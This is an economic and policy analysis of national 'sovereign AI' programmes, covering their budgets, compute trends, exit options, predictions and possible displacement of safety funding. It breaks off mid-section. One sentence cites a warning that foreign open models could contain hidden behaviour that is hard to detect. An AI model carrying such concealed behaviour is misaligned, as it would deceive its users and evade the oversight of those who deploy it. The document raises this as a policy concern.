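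India approved its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with 103.7 billion rupees, then about $1.25 billion, over five years. About 46 billion rupees was for computing power, 20 billion for a centre to develop models and 19 billion for start-ups. The government chose developers in batches and lent them GPUs. The first developer, Sarvam, got 4,096 GPUs for six months and released models of up to 105 billion parameters, trained from scratch, in February 2026. India cared more about having models that work well in its own languages than about matching the leaders, so the mission can succeed from well behind the frontier. Lending chips for six months also gives officials a natural point to stop, since a developer has to ask for more.

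The Gulf states have the money for a frontier project and few domestic checks on it. Neither the United Arab Emirates nor Saudi Arabia has a parliament that could refuse to fund one. Abu Dhabi's state-backed G42 is building a data-centre campus for OpenAI and others that may eventually draw five gigawatts, as much as several nuclear reactors produce. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which is building data centres and Arabic models. The United States can still withhold chips, and Song and colleagues describe how the Emirates obtained American computing power by accepting export controls and limits on working with China. Giving up some control to gain capability is almost the opposite of what other governments mean by sovereignty.

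| Sponsor | Money for models | Money for computers, chips or start-ups | Goal for models | Planned tests | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, contest | 530bn won | – | 95% of the leaders' performance, now industrial use | Knockout rounds | Ministry |
| South Korea, frontier programme | 4.7tn won | 21.3tn won in related projects | A world-class model | No stopping test announced | National Assembly, matching investors |
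| Britain | Part of the £500m fund | Rest of the fund; £750m for a supercomputer and chips | New and cheaper kinds of model | Each investment | Ministers |
| Japan | About ¥1tn over five years | Rapidus and other chip aid | A trillion parameters | Yearly budgets | Ministry, partner firms |
| European Union | Supercomputer time | €20bn fund for gigafactories | At least 400bn parameters | Competitions | Commission, host countries, investors |
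| India | 20bn rupees | 46bn for computing, 19bn for start-ups | Indian languages | Batches of short loans of GPUs | Ministry |
| Emirates, Saudi Arabia | No single figure | Data centres on a gigawatt scale | Arabic and open models | None public | Rulers; Washington, through chip licences |

### Projects already dropped or redirected

None of these governments has openly cancelled a frontier model. Some have given up part of a plan, usually without much fuss.

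Singapore started a S$70 million programme in December 2023 to make language models for South-East Asia. Its researchers trained their first SEA-LION models from scratch on about a trillion tokens, or pieces of words. From 2024 they started with foreign open-weight models, first from Meta and Google, and trained them further on the region's languages. In November 2025 they released a version built on Qwen, which Alibaba had trained on 36 trillion tokens, more than Singapore could have paid for itself.

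Singapore's switch to building on foreign open models was more a change of method than an abandonment, because the goal had been good models for local languages and the new ones handled them better. Little earlier work was lost, since the researchers' Malay, Thai and Tamil text collections and language tests were just as useful with a foreign base. The drawback is that Singapore now depends on companies in California and Hangzhou to keep releasing open models, though it can keep using the ones it has.

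Two months later, Korea removed Naver from its contest for using a much smaller component from the same family of models. Both decisions made sense given each country's goal, since Singapore was judging its models by what they could do, while Korea wanted to know whether Koreans could build every part. But Korea's rule stops a team that is falling behind from using existing models, which is its cheapest option, so the team will usually need to ask for more money instead.

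Abu Dhabi moved from a foreign base model to its own. In September 2025, its AI university and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Qwen. In January 2026, they replaced it with a version built on a base model they had trained themselves. Starting with a foreign model let them release something useful while they learned to make their own.

South Korea also had to redesign a national computing centre, worth more than 2 trillion won, after two tenders in 2025 attracted no bidders. The government had wanted 51 per cent of the company that would run it and the right to make the private partners buy back its shares. It cut its stake to below 30 per cent and dropped the buy-back, and a group led by Samsung SDS then came forward. When companies refuse to bid, a ministry learns of a problem before anyone has spent money on the building. The frontier programme will soon face the same test,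 if the ministry lets companies decline to take part.

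## What the record predicts for sovereign frontier AI

Airliners and chip plants are a useful guide to national AI projects only if the things that sank them, or kept them going, also apply to AI. The comparison rests on four premises:

- Leading developers will outrun any budget that a government fixes in advance.
- A national project that falls behind will do so in plain view.
- Ministers will respond by redefining its goal instead of stopping it.
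- When a project does end, the cause will be politics, money or a departing partner, not a judgement that the technology has failed.

### What the chips are worth after eighteen months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that leading developers have increased the computing power they use to train a model about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. If a government buys enough chips today to match the leaders' largest training run, and the leaders grow fourfold a year, their largest run will use 4^1.5, or 8, times as much computing power after eighteen months. The government's chips will then supply an eighth of what it needs to match that run. At fivefold growth, they will supply about an eleventh.

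A second purchase of the same size would supply only about a sixth of the new requirement, even though chip performance for the same money improves by about 49 per cent a year. Both purchases together would supply about a quarter. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, so matching the leaders again would cost between six and seven times the original sum.

Growth in training compute may slow. Part of it has come from longer training runs, and Epoch AI expects developers to reach the longest sensible run, about nine months, around 2027. The leading companies have also been adding chips faster than the world as a whole, which Epoch AI thinks may become much harder within a few years. The total computing power of AI chips sold is growing 2.5-fold a year. Even if the leaders slowed to that rate, after eighteen months the government's purchase would supply only a quarter of the computing power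 it needed.

Governments also lose time before they buy anything. In February 2025, the European Union announced gigafactories with about 100,000 chips each to train "the most complex, very large, AI models" (ERA Portal Austria, *EU launches InvestAI initiative*, 2025). The call for bids opened seventeen months later, on 30 July 2026 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). On Epoch AI's trend, the leaders' training runs grew almost tenfold in that time. The largest known data centre now has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. The gigafactories will use newer and faster chips than the H100, so the gap in computing power is smaller than the gap in these chip counts. But a very large data centre also takes about two years to build.

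Developers with less computing power can still build capable models, however. Developers of open-weight models have always stayed 6 to 18 months behind the best closed ones on far smaller budgets, according to *What comes next with open models*, from the newsletter Interconnects. Its writer, Nathan Lambert, was surprised that closed models had not pulled further ahead given their makers' much greater computing power, according to a summary by 4o4-ai. Followers can copy methods that already work and train their models on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. A government with an eleventh of the leaders' computing power therefore need not be 18 months behind.

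But a follower's budget has to keep growing too. To stay six months behind the leaders, a follower must match their spending increases half a year later. Unless its methods improve faster than theirs, its costs will also rise about 3.5-fold a year. A government can spend less by staying further behind, but its budget will still have to keep growing.

Europe's newest project aims to skip the catch-up stage by studying new kinds of AI system. Seven countries, including France, Germany and Poland, launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission on 2 December 2026, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), a French presidential press release. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a summary written by AI agents, puts the laboratory's computing power at 100 million GPU-hours a year, or about 11,400 chips running continuously.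 The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues that a non-profit is better placed to try new approaches because commercial laboratories are under pressure to release products. That is a fair reason to fund research, but as a way to reach the frontier, EFAI resembles Japan's attempt to build logic machines, which lost to ordinary computers that were improving faster.

### Public scores and private tests

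Concorde's backers could argue about its sales forecast for ten years, but an AI model gets test scores within days of its release. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index that combines many tests. It measures each leading open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored as well. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so Kimi had been only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights a month earlier.

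Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Its *Open-weight models* put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months for the same skills, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can prepare a model for public questions.

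These figures are for open-weight models, not state projects, but anyone can measure a national model the same way. A large failure would therefore be hard to hide, though a moderate one could be disputed, because a minister could quote the public tests and an opponent the private ones. Companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the true gap may be larger than outsiders can measure.

### Moving the goalposts

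The older record gives the third premise less support than one might expect. Among the nineteen historical exits, only Concorde and America's Strategic Computing Initiative continued for long with a goal much smaller than, or different from, the one their sponsors had approved. Most of the others stopped. But these cases are in the record because they ended visibly, so it may miss projects that quietly changed their purpose and have no clear end date.

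The AI projects fit the pattern better. South Korea has already moved its first contest towards industrial uses while continuing to fund it. The European Commission has chosen the EUROPA consortium to build a model with more than 400 billion parameters that works in all 24 EU languages, which Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said would show "that we can match the best". According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters. EUROPA's model could be very good for its size, but the consortium could meet its target with a model far behind the leaders, so nobody would need to redefine the target.

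Changing the goal can be right, as it was when Singapore stopped training models from scratch and began adapting foreign ones. But changing the goal does harm when the budget stays as large as the old goal required.

### Who might stop paying

A frontier project has to keep buying chips, so a government can end one by not making the next purchase. It doesn't have to announce the decision or abandon a half-built factory, so a lack of money is more likely to end a frontier project than it was to end Concorde. South Korea's frontier programme relies on unexpectedly high tax revenue from the chip boom, which is a risky source of funding because memory-chip prices have often collapsed.

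A change of French president could disrupt EFAI sooner. The lab should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* (2026). France elects a new president that April, and Emmanuel Macron, who hosted the launch, cannot stand again. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reports that he told the closing session Europeans had "no other choice" but to accelerate, but his successor may disagree.

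The EFAI laboratory also depends on its private partners. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) gives their commitments as €800 million over five years, and Telecompaper puts the total at over €1 billion, so the laboratory would lose most of its money if the companies lost interest.

The premise leaves out one important cause, which is that the United States could refuse to license the chips.

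### Leicht's $500 billion project

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates that a project that might reach the frontier would cost about $500 billion over four years. Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, wrote it in the days after Washington forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models in June.

| Item | Cost, $ billion |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips, with secure data centres | 275–300 |
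| Payments and subsidies to limit political opposition | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting chips and taking over public supercomputers | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Foreign AI agents to help write the code | 3 |

The European Union, Canada and Australia would start the project. Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later at a higher price, but Leicht doubts they would risk their security ties with the United States. The coalition would run the developer like a private company, led by perhaps seven founders, each guaranteed hundreds of millions of dollars in pay. Every government would appoint a senior "czar" to deal with the developer. If the United States blocked chip sales, the members would withhold the chipmaking machines and materials that American companies need. Leicht thinks the project might release a frontier model within two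 years.

The governments would own shares in the developer, and a member that left early would lose what it had put in.

Leicht argues that half measures are worthless. If Washington keeps the best models to itself, and those models decide economic and military contests, a country with the second-best model still loses. If Washington shares them, the country can import them and save its money. In either case, Leicht sees no reason for a large public project to build a model that trails the frontier by a few months. Leicht does not expect anyone to spend the $500 billion, and accepts that some readers will take the price as proof that the idea could never work.

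The estimate is rough, as Leicht says, but it is more complete than most because it counts staff, politics and energy as well as chips. Its weakness is that it covers only four years. If the coalition's spending had to rise 3.5-fold a year, in step with the leaders' training costs, it would be about $8 billion in the first year, $360 billion in the fourth and $1.26 trillion in the fifth. The trend will very probably break before then, since global investment in AI is only now approaching $1 trillion a year. But the members would still reach the end of their budget while the frontier was advancing, and they would have to spend more to keep up.

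A government that believes a model just short of the frontier is worthless would find it hard to refuse further funding, because every shortfall would seem to justify more spending. The students in the sunk-cost experiment who wanted to finish the radar-proof plane reasoned in much the same way.

### When to make leaving expensive

Leicht's coalition would deliberately create lock-in by taking the shares of any member that leaves, as Concorde's backers did by leaving an exit clause out of the treaty. Leicht has good reason to want this, because Washington would try to buy members off one at a time, and each departure would leave the rest with a larger share of the cost.

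Suppose several countries have each paid 10 into the project and each still owes 10. The finished model will be worth 30 to each, so each gains 20 by staying. A member that leaves can sell its shares for 8, and Washington offers it a trade deal worth 14. Leaving brings it 22, so it does better to leave. If it must forfeit the shares, leaving brings only 14, so it stays and the project survives.

Now suppose the frontier advances and the model will be worth only 15 to each member. Each would gain 5 by staying, or 8 if they closed the project together and sold the chips, so they should close it. But a member that leaves alone forfeits its shares and gets nothing, so no member wants to leave first. Britain and France may have been in this position in 1964, each waiting for the other to take the blame.

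A forfeit is therefore wise if it penalizes members who leave on their own but lets them close the project together. For example, they could agree at the start that a majority may vote to sell the chips and share the proceeds if the model is more than six months behind on a named test after three years. Leicht proposes the penalty without the joint exit. Adding one would have little downside, though Washington could then try to persuade a majority to close the project.

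### The Oxford blueprint

Seven months before Leicht's plan appeared, Oxford's AI governance initiative published a cheaper one, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It argues that medium-sized powers could reach the frontier if they pooled their computers, researchers and data. Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so ten countries that each train their own pay ten times for much the same thing. The paper projects that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the largest computing cluster $20.6 billion. A group of rich countries could afford either sum.

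Those projections already looked low a year later. Abecassis and colleagues started from a run that cost $480 million in 2025 and assumed that costs would grow 2.4-fold a year. At the 3.5-fold rate that Epoch AI now reports, the 2028 run would cost about $21 billion, three times what they projected. A coalition that had based its budget on the blueprint would have only a third of the money it needed to train its model. The figures also cover one run and one cluster, whereas leading companies may pay for several a year.

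The blueprint counts 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. This makes the case on talent look stronger than it is, because the count includes people who left home years ago and now work for American companies. Some would return for the right project, but the count does not show how many. The members would also start with few chips. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100s, about 7 per cent of the American total.

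Abecassis and colleagues make a good case that a coalition could produce one model near the frontier, but a much weaker case that it could stay there. They admit that keeping up would probably take significantly more investment.

The blueprint also rejects Leicht's all-or-nothing view, on the grounds that even a project that fell short would bring researchers home, collect good data and leave behind useful computers. The same was true of Japan's Fifth Generation project, and the blueprint deserves credit for listing these benefits before the money is spent. But a government that mainly wants trained researchers and computers can pay for them without promising a frontier model, and the blueprint does not compare that option with a frontier project.

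### Is a lagging model worth having?

Leicht's dilemma leaves out intermediate cases. Washington may supply its best models unreliably without cutting off access for good, as with June's nineteen-day interruption. The best model may also matter a great deal for some tasks and hardly at all for others. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) calls the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives the "frontier premium", and argues that a country's strategy should depend on the size of that premium and how fast the frontier moves. The world looks like the outcome Leicht fears when the premium is large and progress is fast, but a lagging model does most of what people need when the premium is small.

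Businesses already behave as though the premium is small for routine work. In *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026), one investor says open models will eventually handle 95 per cent of companies' queries. That is a guess, but Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models were good enough for many routine tasks and could cost up to 50 times less. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), the economist Cristina Caffarra also objects to the idea that Europe must have the latest models almost regardless of what it gives up to get them. She is arguing mainly against trading energy and permits for access to American models, but the same objection applies to a $500 billion project.

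However, this evidence suggests only that a follower's model is useful, not that a government should pay to build one. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro for free, and it is three months behind the frontier. A national model that is nine months behind has to offer something Kimi does not.

A national follower might offer trust. *Against Comparative Advantage* warns that Chinese models could contain hidden behaviour that nobody yet knows how to detect reliably, and that companies may stop releasing their best models. Alibaba had already kept its two latest Qwen models closed. Washington has also considered banning open weights but decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026). A government that distrusts Chinese models can use Amazon's Ergo for now, but it would be another three months behind. If Chinese and American open models both became unavailable, a national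 follower would be worth much more than it is today, and a team already able to train large models would be hard to assemble quickly.

*Against Comparative Advantage*, whose author once worked on the British government task force that decided against a "BritGPT", therefore argues for national models as a permanent fallback, not as rivals to the American ones. Such a fallback is a form of insurance, and it can be worth funding even if the model has no customers. Suppose losing the best American models costs a country $1 billion a day, a free downloaded model avoids 80 per cent of the loss, and a national model avoids 90 per cent. The national model then saves an extra $100 million a day, or $1.9 billion over an interruption as long as June's. A programme costing $3.5 billion, about what South Korea plans to spend, would pay for itself only if two such interruptions came before the model was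 out of date. If the cut-off were permanent, the programme would pay for itself in five weeks. The case for insurance thus depends almost entirely on the chance of a long cut-off and on how much better the national model is than the downloaded one.

The steelmaker POSCO shows that a country can succeed against expert advice about its comparative advantage. But Japanese steelmakers were willing to teach the Koreans, while AI developers are trying to stop others from learning. According to Leicht, Anthropic restricts the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones. He thinks followers will fall further behind as AI systems do more of the research, though the lag figures do not yet show the gap widening.

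### Resale, reuse and short cycles

An AI project is much easier to exit than Concorde was because others can use its computer chips. Elon Musk's company xAI struggled to compete with the leaders and rented its Colossus cluster to Anthropic, which pays $1.25 billion a month for it, according to Leicht. A government could do the same, or give its chips to universities. If resale prices follow the cost of new computing power, a chip loses a third of its value in a year and about 70 per cent in three, though prices may fall more slowly in a shortage.

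In the stopping rule, this makes S positive, so continuing is harder to justify. It also lets a minister end the project without admitting that the money was wasted. But a failed project is easier to disguise when its machines are busy. Officials can truthfully report that researchers are using every chip, even if the model is poor.

AI's short development cycles should also reveal failure sooner. Mitsubishi needed years to discover each delay to its airliner, whereas AI companies release new models every few months, so the minister who approved a project may still be in office when it fails. But a project's backers can also excuse each failure by pointing to the next model, which is always a few months away and may well be better. Korea dealt with this sensibly for individual teams by scheduling its knockout rounds in advance.

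### Predictions

The chances below are judgements, made in early December 2026. Lags are by Raschka's method and on the same index.

| Prediction | Chance | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers' training compute at least triples during 2027 | 75% | Epoch AI estimates growth below threefold |
| On 3 December 2027, the best open-weight model is two to eight months behind | 75% | A lag outside that range |
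| By the end of 2027, no state-funded model trained from scratch outside the United States and China comes within six months of the best public model | 85% | One such model |
| By the end of 2027, no group of governments has committed $50 billion, a tenth of Leicht's budget, to one AI developer | 97% | Signed agreements or approved budgets for that sum |
| EFAI misses its planned start in the second quarter of 2027 | 65% | Its own researchers are running experiments on its shared computers by 30 June 2027 |
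| If South Korea's frontier model is more than six months behind at the end of 2028, the government is still funding the programme | 80% | The government has ended the programme |
| By the end of 2029, South Korea's frontier programme, Japan's trillion-parameter project or EFAI has closed or officially changed its goal | 85% | All three are still pursuing their original goals |
| If one of those three closes by then, its sponsor mainly blames money, politics or partners | 75% | The sponsor says that the model was too far behind |

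Extending a trend line is not enough to make a reliable forecast. In June 2026, Dborin's *Prediction* extended one to forecast that open-weight models would catch up with closed ones on 3 December. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

A Korean model within six months of the leaders by the end of 2027 would weaken the comparison with airliners and chip plants the most. It would show that a few billion dollars and 10,000 chips can make up for a very large disadvantage in computing power, at least once. If open-weight models instead fell more than eight months behind, Leicht would look right about followers. Governments would then have a stronger reason to want their own frontier model, but it would also be harder to build. If a government closed a project because its model had fallen too far behind, and said so, it would be doing what Britain and France never did with Concorde.

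## What sovereign AI spending takes from safety work

When a national AI project falls behind, taxpayers bear most of the loss. Safety work may also lose out, because it competes with such projects for chips and engineers and often needs the same minister's approval. South Korea's science ministry planned to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027 and less than 30 billion won on AI safety and trust, according to 박 (2026) in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. This 224-fold gap does not show that the national model took resources from safety work.

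### What counts as displacement

A sovereign AI project displaces safety work when it takes money, computing power, staff or attention that safety work would otherwise have received. Chips cost far more than evaluators, so a government could fund safety work generously and still spend a hundred times as much on a model. Proving displacement would require comparing what safety work received with what it would have received without the project, and nobody can observe the second amount.

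Sovereign AI spending could displace safety work if one official funds both from a shared budget. Displacement becomes likely if that official cuts safety funding as the AI project's costs rise, moves evaluators onto the project, or gives it machines that safety researchers were using. Concorde displaced the BAC 3-11 airliner in a similar way, because ministers liked the BAC 3-11 but cancelled it when they could not afford both. A safety cut made for some other reason, such as poor work by the safety institute, would not count as displacement.

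Sovereign AI spending can also displace safety work while both budgets are growing, if the safety budget would otherwise have grown faster. This is probably the most common kind of displacement, and it is almost impossible to prove.

### Five budgets

| Sponsor | Money for safety | Safety staff | Money for sovereign AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £66m in 2025–26, then £60m a year planned; £120m added in October 2026 | Over 100 technical staff | Up to £500m for start-ups; over £1bn for public AI computers |
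| South Korea | Under 30bn won for 2027 | Six technical evaluators | 4.6tn won for the frontier programme |
| Japan | – | A few dozen in 2025 | About ¥1tn over five years for one model |
| Canada | C$50m over five years | – | C$2bn for computing |
| European Union | €9m contract for technical help | About 125 in the AI Office in 2025, most of them not evaluators | €20bn fund for gigafactories, partly private |

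Britain planned to spend about six times as much on start-ups and public AI computers as on its safety institute. Canada promised forty times as much for computing as for its safety institute, and South Korea's frontier programme will cost more than 150 times the science ministry's safety budget. These ratios are rough because the figures cover different periods and activities.

The staff numbers are also imprecise. South Korea's institute has six people who test models, compared with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States, according to Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (2026). But Britain's AI Security Institute claims "100+ technical staff", so the figure of 200 may include people who do other work. Even on the lower count, Britain has at least sixteen times as many as South Korea.

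The Korean institute was always meant to be small. It opened in November 2024 with eight people on loan from a state electronics institute and planned to grow to about 30, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. Having only six evaluators almost two years later is a poor result, but the national model would have displaced safety work only if it had taken the missing staff or the money for their salaries.

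### Money from one pot

Britain offers the best test because it publishes the most detail and funds both sovereign AI and safety work from the same budget. In the 2025 spending review, the science department received £2 billion for its AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. This covered £240 million for the AI Security Institute, the expansion of public computers, and up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit, which runs the start-up fund.

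At first, sovereign AI spending appeared to be displacing safety funding. DSIT (2025) planned to cut the institute's budget from £66 million to £60 million in April 2026 and hold it there until 2030. The Sovereign AI Unit's main funding was due to start that month, according to Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Unit*. DSIT said £60 million was enough to maintain current operations, although a flat budget buys less each year as prices rise.

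But the department's whole budget was growing. In May 2026, DSIT (2026) asked Parliament for an extra £150 million for its digital economy unit, mainly for AI computers and Sovereign AI. That increase was two and a half times the safety institute's annual budget. The department's total capital budget rose by £723 million, so it did not need to take £6 million from the institute to pay for start-ups.

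In October the government added many times the amount it had cut. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute and £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund. If the institute spends the money evenly over the three financial years to 2030, its budget will rise to £100 million a year. Britain is therefore evidence against the view that sovereign AI spending displaces safety work, at least while the Treasury is willing to add money to both.

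The department's rules could still hurt safety work when budgets are tighter. The department can move money between programmes, and it plans to "double down on investments or new discoveries which will drive growth or deliver impact". That could favour a start-up fund, which can point to jobs and share prices, over a safety institute, whose best result is often that nothing goes wrong.

In Korea the total was growing even faster. The government's AI budget nearly tripled to 9.9 trillion won in 2026, according to MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025). The science ministry's share then rose by 84 per cent for 2027, according to 서. A ministry with that much new money could have paid for a few dozen evaluators without cutting the frontier programme, so low priority explains Korea's small safety budget better than displacement does.

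The ministry's figure may also leave out some relevant work. The same budget pays for AI systems that detect and block hacking. These systems protect people from some of the harms that safety researchers worry about, but they do not show whether a new model is safe to release.

Canada also funded safety and computing from the same budget, announcing its safety institute and C$2 billion for computing together in 2024. But the institute was new, so it had no earlier funding to cut.

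### Who gets the computing hours?

Computing power is harder to share than money because a Treasury can increase a budget much faster than anyone can build a new computer, which takes a year or more. Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful supercomputer, has 5,448 GPUs, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. If all of them ran nonstop for a year, they would provide about 48 million GPU hours.

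Start-ups asked for more than that within three months. The Sovereign AI Fund received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Meeting those requests would occupy all of Isambard-AI for seventeen months. In June the fund responded by doubling the computing power available to its companies through the AI Research Resource, the national network that includes Isambard-AI.

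Unless the extra hours came from idle or newly installed machines, other users lost them. The safety institute probably did not lose the most. In its 2025 Compute Roadmap, the UK government promised to reserve capacity for both the institute and the Sovereign AI Unit, and to let each decide how to use its share. The institute also reports that it has priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing equipment.

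University safety researchers have less protection. They have to compete in open calls, and UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* lists materials, fusion, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technology and AI-driven research as priorities. The list does not include safety, but it is not exhaustive, and a good safety proposal might fit under AI-driven research. The largest award is 1.4 million GPU hours, equivalent to 160 GPUs running for a year.

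Competition for time on the machines will probably get worse before it eases. In mid-2025 the government warned that most of the country's public research computers would reach the end of their lives within eighteen months, so their users will need other machines. It also plans to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030, which would leave room for everybody if it happens on time. Publishing how many hours safety researchers outside government received before and after June 2026 would show whether they lost computing time.

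### Researchers and ministers

There is no well-documented case of a national AI project hiring away a safety institute's staff. Private developers are the stronger competitors for staff because they pay more and have better models. But a project on the scale Leicht describes would change this. It would pay about 150 senior researchers $5–8 million a year each. The British institute's entire 2025–26 budget, roughly $88 million, would cover eleven to seventeen of them.

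Leicht also wants every member government to give its "czar" a team of policy specialists like the British taskforce that became the world's first AI safety institute. Few people in any country have both the technical knowledge and the government experience this requires, and many of them already work on safety. In a smaller country, a smaller project could do the same damage to safety work. If three of South Korea's six evaluators joined the frontier programme, the country's safety institute would lose half its testing capacity, and the programme would gain little.

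The evidence is weakest on whether sovereign AI spending takes ministers' attention from safety work. In the foreword to the department's July annual report (DSIT, 2026), the science secretary, Liz Kendall, praised the new Sovereign AI fund, quantum computers and Barnsley's selection as a "Tech Town", but did not mention the AI Security Institute. The department's top civil servant discussed the institute at some length in the same report. A minister's foreword is mainly publicity, so this shows what Kendall thought would impress readers more than what Kendall worked on.

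The October package, by contrast, included £120 million for the institute, £165 million for protection against biological threats and £130 million for cyber defence, and the Treasury listed all of this before the money for British AI companies. Most of it, though, will defend the country against misuse of AI and will do little to make the models themselves more trustworthy.

Britain's clearest change of purpose was at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. In July 2025 the then science secretary proposed shifting its focus to national security, defence and sovereign capability, according to Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025). A peer later asked how the government would stop a new cyber-defence programme from reducing the money for the institute's other AI research, and the minister replied that defence was only one of its three main themes.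 The worry was reasonable, since the institute had written official guidance on AI ethics and safety in 2019. But defence was a larger part of the new purpose than sovereign AI, and the minister did not identify any safety project that lost its funding.

A large national project can also draw attention to safety. Lee Ju-hee, the governing-party lawmaker who obtained the Korean budget figures, used the 224-fold gap to argue for more safety money. The argument would have been much weaker if the ministry had also been spending very little on the national project. But it does not seem to have dominated the debate. The day after the National Assembly passed the budget, 김 reported that companies and academics were urging the government to buy more Korean AI.

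### The breeder reactor

One official at the US Atomic Energy Commission once controlled both kinds of spending. In the 1960s, American power companies began ordering large numbers of light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel. The commission's engineers were more interested in the breeder, a reactor that produces more fuel than it consumes. President Nixon made the breeder a national priority in 1971.

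Milton Shaw, who ran the commission's reactor development from 1964 to 1973, was in charge of the breeder and of most safety research on light-water reactors. He thought light-water reactors were a finished commercial product and their manufacturers should pay for any further research. The commission's safety advisers and its own regulatory staff disagreed. They wanted to know whether emergency cooling water would reach the fuel if a large pipe broke, because without it the fuel could melt.

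In 1970 and 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small electrically heated model of a reactor, and most of the emergency water escaped before it reached the core. The model was too crude to prove that a real reactor would fail, but power companies had already ordered dozens of reactors. The Loss-of-Fluid Test, a much better experiment, used a small working reactor. The Atomic Energy Commission had begun planning it in the early 1960s, but engineers did not run its first nuclear-powered test until December 1978. Part of the core of a light-water reactor at Three Mile Island melted less than four months later.

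J. Samuel Walker, for many years the official historian of American nuclear regulation, supports the claim that the breeder's priority held back safety research. But tight federal budgets during the Vietnam War also contributed, and the Loss-of-Fluid Test suffered from design changes and Shaw's demanding quality rules. It would therefore be too strong to say that the breeder "starved" safety research. The commission continued to fund the work, but too slowly for the number of reactors being built.

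In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission's new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from Milton Shaw's reactor development division, and he resigned. The next year Congress abolished the commission and gave regulation to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission with its own research office, so the breeder reactor's managers could no longer cover cost overruns by delaying safety tests.

The demonstration reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, was one of the six American technology programmes that Cohen and colleagues studied. Its estimated cost rose from about $400 million to around $4 billion, and Congress refused to continue funding it in October 1983, by which time roughly $1.7 billion had been spent. The savings did not go to safety research. The regulator's research budget shrank during the 1980s, when the government was trying to reduce its deficit and nobody was ordering new reactors.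 Stopping a project that competes with safety work removes one threat to the safety budget, but somebody still has to ask for the money.

### Why the loss would last

The British figures come from a period of rising budgets. Displacement becomes more likely when a project overspends and the Treasury won't add money.

Suppose a department has £1,000 million a year for AI. It owes £700 million of this on contracts for a national model's chips, electricity and staff, and spends £240 million on university research and £60 million on safety. The model's bill then rises by a tenth, to £770 million. Breaking the contracts would be expensive, so the department covers the extra £70 million by cutting research and safety by the same proportion. The safety budget falls by £14 million, nearly a quarter, although nobody decided that safety matters less.

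If the higher spending continues, so does the cut to safety work. Lock-in makes that spending hard for the department to reduce, so a loss that might have lasted one year becomes permanent.

The cuts may also fall more heavily on safety work than on the national model. Contractors, investors, a host region and a minister who has promised success all have a stake in the model, while a safety institute has perhaps a hundred researchers, who can find other jobs within weeks. Cohen and colleagues found the same imbalance between large demonstration plants and small research programmes. A minister also has a reason to neglect evaluators even when there is enough money, because they may embarrass the sponsor by reporting that the national model is unsafe.

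Their small size protects safety budgets only slightly. Closing the institute in this example would still leave the department £10 million short, so a sensible official would look for larger savings elsewhere. But departments often share out cuts by formula, and an institute of about a hundred researchers that loses nearly a quarter of its budget may have to give up whole areas of testing.

If a national AI model fails, safety researchers can still use its chips, whereas nobody could have tested light-water cooling in a half-built breeder reactor. A government that expects to reuse the chips should decide in advance who gets them, because start-ups and universities will want them too.

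### The case that national developers add to safety

Although sovereign AI can compete with safety work for resources, its supporters argue that it could also increase the supply of safety research, and they have some good evidence.

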